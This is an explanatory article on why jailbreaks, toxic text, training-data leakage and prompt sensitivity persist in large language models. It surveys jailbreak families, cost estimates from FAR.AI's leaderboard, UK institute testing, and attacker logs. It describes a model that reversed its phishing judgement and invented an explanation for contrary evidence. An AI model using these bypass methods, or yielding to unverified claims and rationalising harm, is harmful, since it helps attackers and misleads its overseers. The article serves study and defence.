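# Jailbreaks, toxic text, training-data leakage and prompt-wording sensitivity in large language models: why these failures persist

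## What are the four failures, and what kind of system has them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by estimating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants and a growing number of programs that carry out tasks for users. Developers train the models to be useful and to refuse requests for dangerous help, and most of the time this works. But four failures have persisted through several generations of models: they give help they were trained to refuse, write abusive text, repeat passages of their training data, and change an answer when someone rewords the question.

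### The failures, and who runs into them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a developer might train a homework tutor to give hints and withhold finished answers. A pupil who asks for the answer gets a hint, but then gets the answer by burying the same question inside a different task. Developers worry that people will use the same technique to get help with weapons or breaking into computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, concluded that companies still cannot fully stop their systems from assisting with even well-known crimes.

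Toxic text is rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning. For example, a user might ask for a light-hearted preview of a football match and get a paragraph insulting one club's supporters. Researchers usually give each output a toxicity score using a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and rarely read all the outputs themselves.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Memorisation is the encoding of specific training passages in those weights, and extraction is getting such a passage back out. A model given the opening line of a famous nineteenth-century poem may well continue it word for word, which does no harm. Some memorisation is necessary, since a model that retained nothing could not name a capital city. But models also retain people's contact details and whole newspaper articles (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring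 Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*), neither of which they need in order to write fluently.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. For example, a model asked which of four cities is the capital of Australia might pick Canberra when the options are lettered A to D, but Sydney when they are numbered 1 to 4.

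Most jailbreaks require an attacker, as does deliberate extraction of training data. But some jailbreaks can happen unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues note research in which chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data, and someone can write in such a language, Swahili for example, without intending an attack. Toxic text, prompt sensitivity and accidental repetition of training data do not require an attacker either.

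Aerni and colleagues measured accidental copying. They gave models from four companies 3,696 ordinary writing tasks and searched for the output in ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, between about 7 and 15 per cent of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and some of those strings are stock phrases. But chance does not explain all of the overlap, which was almost twice as high when the models wrote news articles about events in their training data as when they wrote about later events. Long copies were rare. About 2.5 per cent of outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. The longest came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server.

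A model can reproduce much more of its training text when an attacker tries to extract it. *Mimir* (2026), a paper on a small model with under two billion weights, reports an audit that checked the model's output against all 141 million of its training documents for copied runs of 50 tokens or more. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is a stricter test than 50 characters. A thousand ordinary prompts produced such runs from two documents, while two thousand prompts that each began with a piece of real training text produced them from 847. That is still a tiny share of the documents, and many of the longer matches were code, formulas or sequences of numbers.

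### How a model is made

The model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If x is the prompt and y is an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a passage. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it does so about three times in five. This is roughly the difference between a passage the model has half learned and one it has memorised.

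The probabilities come from a formula called the softmax. The network first computes a score s for each token, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give it in this form:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less varied. With T at 1, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token has a score of −5, it gets about 0.0006. Halving the temperature lowers that to less than one in a million, but it stays above zero because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The model therefore gives every sequence of tokens, including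 unwelcome ones, some probability, though usually a minute one.

The system writes by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. Anyone measuring prompt sensitivity has to separate the effect of the wording from this ordinary variation. Two alternatives are greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely token, and top-k sampling, which keeps the k most likely tokens and sets the probability of the rest to zero. So although the softmax itself gives every token a probability above zero, a product that uses it may not.

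Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network practises predicting the next token across a very large body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is a base model, a language model that continues text and has not yet been trained in how to behave. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. It has also learned from any abusive language in the text. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which built a simulated chatbot user out of a base model, warns that such a model could be more prone to toxic language than one with the usual later training. This was an expectation rather than a measurement, but it follows from how base models learn.

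The later training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, including refusals. Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Safety training is the part of this training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful text.

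Human approval is only a stand-in for safety or truth, and Bengio and colleagues list flattery of the user among the side effects of training on it. A more basic concern is that these methods move probability from some outputs to others. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that outputs that were possible before such training often remain possible afterwards, only less likely.

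### The layers of a product

Few people use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Four layers matter for safety.

The core of the system is the model, which is trained to refuse some requests. The company running the product adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Separate classifiers, called filters, screen what goes into the model or comes out of it. The company also monitors account behaviour over time, which lets it act against the customer rather than the message.

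These layers interact. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a classifier that detects a possible attempt to produce spam can trigger extra instructions in the system prompt, and in a narrow set of cases the company stops the response. Users who repeatedly break the rules can receive a warning or lose their accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which also refuses a broader range of computer security requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this is not a count of jailbreakers, because the company also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or connecting from unsupported countries.

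Any published failure rate therefore depends on which layers were switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, reports jailbreak tests on the model without the safeguards that customers would face, and states that they measure a single layer. An outside test of the finished product measures all the layers together. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the extra safeguards can make the product's underlying model look better than it is. The outer layers also help more with some failures than with others. A filter can look for dangerous instructions or insults, but it will have much more trouble detecting a paragraph copied from somebody's old tutorial, or a wrong answer that the model would have got right if the question had been worded differently.

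Users of a closed model send requests to the company's servers, so the company can keep every layer in place and repair a layer when someone finds a flaw in it. Anyone can download and alter the trained weights of an open-weight model. Whoever downloads it gets the innermost layer and decides whether to add others. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

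Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions, often in a web page or document the model will read, to override the ones it should follow. Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing the two terms.

### Small probabilities and many tries

Suppose a model produces some unwanted output with probability p each time it answers. It avoids the output with probability 1 − p, and avoids it in n independent tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the output at least once is therefore:

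1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, the probability that the output appears at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. About 3,000 tries raise this to 95 per cent. A tester who stops after 100 tries has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the output, and will probably report no problem.

Even a low average rate of bad outputs can be a failure. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Ordinary users don't deliberately retry, but together they send enough requests to produce rare outputs. In a billion requests, an output with a probability of one in a million appears about a thousand times.

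Hayes and colleagues used the formula to show that the standard test for extraction misses cases. The test gives the model the first part of a training passage, generates one continuation with greedy sampling, and checks whether it matches the rest. For one passage, greedy sampling chose a wrong token where the correct one was the model's second choice, and the output no longer matched the passage from there on. With top-k sampling, the same model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the passage exactly. By the formula, it would produce the passage at least once in ten tries about 83 per cent of the time. The researchers also generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the formula's predictions. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to models that do not have to write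 from left to right.

Real prompts differ in how risky they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the more general version, in which each prompt i has its own probability pᵢ:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

An average hides these differences. A failure rate of one in a thousand could mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. In the second case, anyone who finds the bad prompt can cause the failure at will. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, and that it grows predictably enough with the number of prompts to forecast. They measured the failure probabilities of a small set of prompts, fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to sets up to hundreds of times larger. Across their main tests of misuse, the forecast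 for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. That is rough, but a test that only counted failures in the small set might have found none.

Some developers now score models on repeated attacks. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker gets a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. On that measure, a model that withstands 99 per cent of single attacks would withstand 100 in a row only about 37 per cent of the time. This figure assumes that the attacks are independent, which overstates the model's resistance because the attackers in OpenAI's test adjust their approach after each reply.

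## What kinds of jailbreak are known, and how hard are they to find now?

Most known jailbreaks belong to a small number of families. Researchers compare them by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or computer crime, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each question.

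### The main families

Role-play and fiction jailbreaks place a harmful request inside a story or ask the model to play a character who would answer it. In others, the user claims the authority or permission to receive the answer, as when a pupil tells the homework tutor, "I'm the teacher." Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes Wharton School research suggesting that models may be vulnerable to many of the persuasion tactics that work on people.

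Other attackers disguise the request by translating it, encoding it or turning it into an image, because safety training covered these forms less well or a filter cannot read them. Others fill a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and the model continues the pattern.

Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several turns. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares this with single-message attacks on 15 closed models. Single messages succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns between 8 and 88 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 went from about 2 to 11 per cent and GPT-5.4 from about 3 to 25 per cent, so a low success rate for single messages can be misleading. However, all three versions of Amazon's Nova resisted attacks over several turns better than single messages.

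In automated search, a program attacks the model and uses the reply to improve its next attempt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested four kinds of automated attack on Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. According to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), the best attack, without help from human specialists, succeeded on 11.5 per cent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1 per cent of those to Claude Fable 5. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

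An attacker who retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing doesn't need a clever prompt. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Davies said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Attackers can also combine techniques, which is often more effective than using one alone. A model may resist a role-play attack and a disguised request separately but fail when one prompt contains both. There are too many possible combinations for a developer to test them all.

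### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested a sample of these combinations on four leading closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test worked.

The team collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three could carry a harmful request on their own. The rest strengthened the attack, disguised it or followed up on the model's first reply. Even with limits on which techniques could go together, they allowed more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together another 500.

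The researchers tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and only combinations that passed that round were tried on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain.

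| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

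Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Only 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 2 and 46 per cent. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, since random and expert-guided combinations nearly always did best in the same domains.

Results were better in biology, where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Among the expert-guided combinations, the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and Grok 4.5 had none, although the newer model did no better overall in the other domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a different impression, reporting that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in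 every domain.

The zeros in biology also need some caution because the team's scoring missed some successful jailbreaks. Three automated evaluators had to agree that an answer was harmful, relevant and detailed enough. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the evaluators had wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones but had missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on every biological request would score about 67 per cent and fail the 75 per cent test. They can't have been spread quite evenly, because Grok 4.3 still reached ten, but the counts for the weaker models are probably too low. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI are less doubtful because people also read 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful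 jailbreaks.

### What the $14,000 figure means

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. The team divided what it had spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone, the average was $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those in the count were near copies of each other. So Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first one. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on 103 in total. The expected cost is:

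cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the first test. N is the number of combinations, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so N / W is roughly how many combinations the attacker must try. R is a correction that raises the cost when the successful combinations are near copies of one another. By this measure, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where one existed, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

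If no combination in the sample works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, even though the sample could have missed a rare jailbreak. The researchers therefore replaced W with about 3, using a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. A sample with none is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, and that an attacker would have to try more than 300 combinations on average. With the cost of testing each combination included, this gave a lower bound of about $14,200.

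The bound applies to someone who searches the same pool of techniques in the same way, and a person with a better idea could spend much less. The bound is also the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, so it can't show which is stronger. FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread in cost compares the $58 average with a bound from the second method. If both figures come from the second method, the gaps are still very large, with the bound about 87 times Grok 4.5's median cost across domains and 36 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

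The most important omission was automated search. Timm and colleagues used only fixed prompts and scripted follow-ups, because searching against a live model would have cost too much across so many requests. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where the leaderboard tests found no jailbreaks. They also tested models only in conversation, not as agents carrying out long tasks, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. A detailed answer may be wrong, and an attacker may not be able to tell.

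For these reasons FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum requirement, which it calls the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, and passing it does not show that a model is secure. To meet the standard, a model should have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques works reliably in the five domains. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already use, chiefly layers of filters and monitors around the model.

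This seems a sensible way to use the results, though the rankings go out of date quickly. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), an August report from a security company with its own index, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But a later version of the index, in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. This suggests that the July result for Grok 4.5 is a poor guide to its successors, although Grok 4.7 may not meet FAR.AI's standard, since F5 uses a different test.

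### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a jailbreak is to find in hours of expert work, and its experts can adapt their attacks as they go. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. The jailbreaks drew out prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

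Some systems had become much harder to break. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. A novice would presumably take far longer. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, in one of the domains that developers defend most heavily, and the institute warns that progress can look rapid or very limited depending on which systems and requests one tests.

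Protection against jailbreaks can vary by type of harm. In an example Davies gave, finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies sometimes build a monitor for one kind of harm and rely on the model's training for the rest. Biological weapons may also be easier to guard against because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about them, whereas in computer security, attackers and defenders often want the same information.

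The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better when it compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A straight-line relationship with capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the differences in safeguards to the effort that companies put into building and testing them. *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, which includes models trained to reason before answering, likewise found that better reasoning did not necessarily bring better security.

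Reasoning can still make a particular model harder to jailbreak. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else in the test, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by about 45 percentage points. Timm and colleagues also found that models were generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, and suggest that the extra deliberation gives a model more opportunity to notice an attack. However, a more capable model from another company may still have weak safeguards.

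The institute's experts have continued to jailbreak newer models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so a model with a clean result on the leaderboard may still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker with a few hours to work on it.

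According to the security company Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in that model in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as searching for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that the search continues after release.

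### Why public claims are hard to settle

Researchers and hobbyists also announce jailbreaks on social media, often within days of a model's release, and the quality of these claims varies widely. In June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. A few screenshots may show that a model answered some requests it should have refused, but showing that a jailbreak is universal requires measuring its success rate across a whole domain.

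Outsiders usually can't check claims about jailbreaks, because publishing a method would help attackers, and companies keep most of their findings private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that the reporting system makes this worse. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements and the companies grade the reports themselves. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI and so has an interest in outside testing, but the complaint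 seems fair, because companies have a reason to play down the severity of the reports they investigate, and the public gets no answer when a company ignores a report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's own test, to help with cyberattacks.

### What real attackers do

Laboratory tests show what a determined expert can achieve, but there is less evidence about what criminals do. Some have left logs of their conversations with AI systems where others could find them. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), an analysis by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, examines prompt logs and related files from users of tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the models were closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

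Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Claims to own the target were among the most common, and models often accepted them without verification. Other attackers presented their work as a security exercise, or split a harmful project into parts that looked harmless separately. These are among the simplest kinds of jailbreak, and attackers seldom needed anything more elaborate. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

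One man with little understanding of programming asked for a tool that could flood a website with traffic, supposedly to test his home network. The model built it. His later requests revealed that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and the model repeatedly objected, but by then he had the basic tool. Another operator wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first described the plan as close to phishing. After the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his site, the model reversed its assessment and made up an explanation for the evidence against his claim.

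Both cases show a weakness that a test of single prompts would miss. The model could recognise the harm, but it either did so too late or dropped its objection in response to an unsupported claim. Unlike a request for a nerve agent, a request to test a network is often legitimate, and a model that demanded proof every time would be of little use to security professionals.

Skill still limited what attackers could do. Talos found that novices could build malicious tools that worked but had few functions and were hard to improve, while experienced attackers built highly effective ones. In a more ambitious case, described in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

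Refusal by one model need not stop an attack. One attacker in the Talos logs abandoned a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. The logs can't be used to estimate how often safeguards work, because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and those who gave up after a refusal had less reason to leave much behind. They also provide little evidence about weapons of mass destruction, where the strongest companies concentrate their defences.

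## Why does safety training not stop jailbreaks?

Leading models refuse nearly all openly harmful questions, but many answer the same questions when someone disguises them. This is partly because safety training covers fewer situations than the rest of a model's training and sometimes conflicts with it. Safety training also changes little of what a model does after it has begun an answer.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

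*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that later papers still build on. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or writing a very unlikely continuation. For example, a pupil might give the homework tutor so many rules about the form of its reply that no ordinary refusal would satisfy them.

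The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. If the tutor practised refusing only in English, it may understand and answer a question in Welsh that it should refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety tests and tried about 30 jailbreaks on them, most of which they designed around the two causes. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of the requests and Claude none. With the best combined attack, GPT-4 answered 94 per cent, and each model answered every request under at least one of the jailbreaks. The researchers then tried 317 more requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the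 three best methods worked on 96 per cent of these for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for Claude.

One attack used instructions that made refusing awkward, and it worked on 25 per cent of the requests to GPT-4. In a control, the researchers reversed those instructions and kept the rest of the prompt, and the attack worked on none. This suggests that the attack succeeded because the instructions conflicted with refusing, and not just because the prompt was strange. But the researchers couldn't see how either company had trained its model, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

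Both causes persist in larger models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, so encoded attacks rarely worked on it. GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety training has to cover each new ability a model gains, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They think competing objectives come from the training method itself, because the usual form of RLHF trains a model to refuse but also penalises it for moving too far from the base model.

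Training against known attacks helps only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak in the test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request that used role-play. Yet it was as vulnerable as GPT-4 to an attacker who could choose among attack methods.

Mismatched generalisation persists in newer models. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote harmful requests in unfamiliar literary and scholarly styles and sent them to 31 frontier models. The plain versions succeeded 3.84 per cent of the time and the rewritten ones about 55 per cent. Attacks on Anthropic's models had the lowest success rate, about 17 per cent, while the rate for several companies' models was above 65 per cent. Style probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the rewritten prompts also gave the model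 an analytical task that concealed the aim. But both versions had the same harmful goal, so a model that refused because of the goal should have refused both. Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusal still depends too much on familiar wording.

### Safety training changes mainly the first few words

Another weakness is in how safety training changes a model's answers, whatever the prompt looks like. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of their answers. They called this shallow safety alignment.

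Refusals tend to begin in the same way. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B (a model with seven billion weights) opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the requests, but when the researchers started its answers with a short apology and refusal, that share fell to about 2 per cent. For the base model of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85 to 1 per cent. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing, so a model only needs to learn the opening to appear safe.

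The reverse is also true. When the answer already began with some harmful text, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent. The product formula for the probability of a whole answer shows how a model can look safe and have this weakness. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer to the prompt x, and h₂ to hₘ are the rest, then:

p(harmful answer | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ … hₘ | x, h₁)

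Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. In the extreme case, that probability is 0, but the probability of the rest of the answer given the first token is 1. The model would then never start the harmful answer on its own, but would always finish it if something else supplied the first token.

Qi and colleagues argue that several kinds of jailbreak work because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Some attacks search for a prompt that makes a compliant opening more likely, after which the model tends to keep complying. Others sample many answers until one does not start with a refusal. The concentration on early tokens also helps to explain why a little retraining can undo safety training. A few updates on harmful examples raised the attack success rate for Llama 2 from 1.5 to 88 per cent, and the largest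 changes were in the first tokens.

Jailbreaks still work partly because safety training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't begin giving dangerous instructions and then change their minds, so the data contains no examples of this. In RLHF, the developer scores answers that the model itself has written. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

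### Why later words get less training

Even when the training data include a complete refusal, the later words may teach the model less than the first ones. Training works by adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, which for a correct token with probability p is −log p. The gradient shows how much the loss would change if each number in the model changed slightly, and so how hard training pushes on that number. With the temperature at 1, the softmax formula gives the loss in terms of the token's score s, which researchers call its logit:

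−log p = −s + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The gradient of this loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), so training pushes up the correct token's score with strength 1 − p. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The push is then 0.98. Later in the same refusal, the earlier words make the next one nearly certain, with a probability of 0.98, so the push is only 0.02, or 49 times smaller. The model therefore learns little from the later words.

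Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some point in an answer, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They prove that the gradient of the model's probabilities at these later positions is below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the scores respond to the weights. The result holds through repeated steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO if the steps are small enough. Training therefore changes the start of the answer and leaves the rest close to the base model.

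The assumption fits real models only loosely. Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities in two Llama base models rose sharply after the first few tokens but then levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the push is 0.5, which is about half the push on the first token in the example and much more than a forty-ninth of it. The theorem's bound becomes C, which is no restriction. An answer also has many more late tokens than early ones, so the combined effect of the late tokens could be large.

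Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where a sentence can continue in many equivalent ways. This seems reasonable, because if a model is undecided between "help with that" and "assist with this", training on the correct word teaches it phrasing and little about whether to refuse. But the argument goes beyond the theorem, which explains why the effect should exist and doesn't predict its size.

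Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also blame weak gradients at late positions, but for a different reason (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*). Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a training signal from many parts of the answer, while the last tokens influence only themselves. The researchers compared a safety-trained Llama model's predictions with a base model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. However, the tokens that the base model still favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining difference relates to harm.

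### Training a model to recover

The natural remedy is to train models to recover from answers that start badly. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, and trained Llama 2 7B on them along with ordinary harmless requests. When the model's answer was made to begin with five harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42 to 3 per cent. With 40 harmful tokens, it fell from 57 to 4.5 per cent. The model lost little general quality, as its answers beat those of a reference model 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent.

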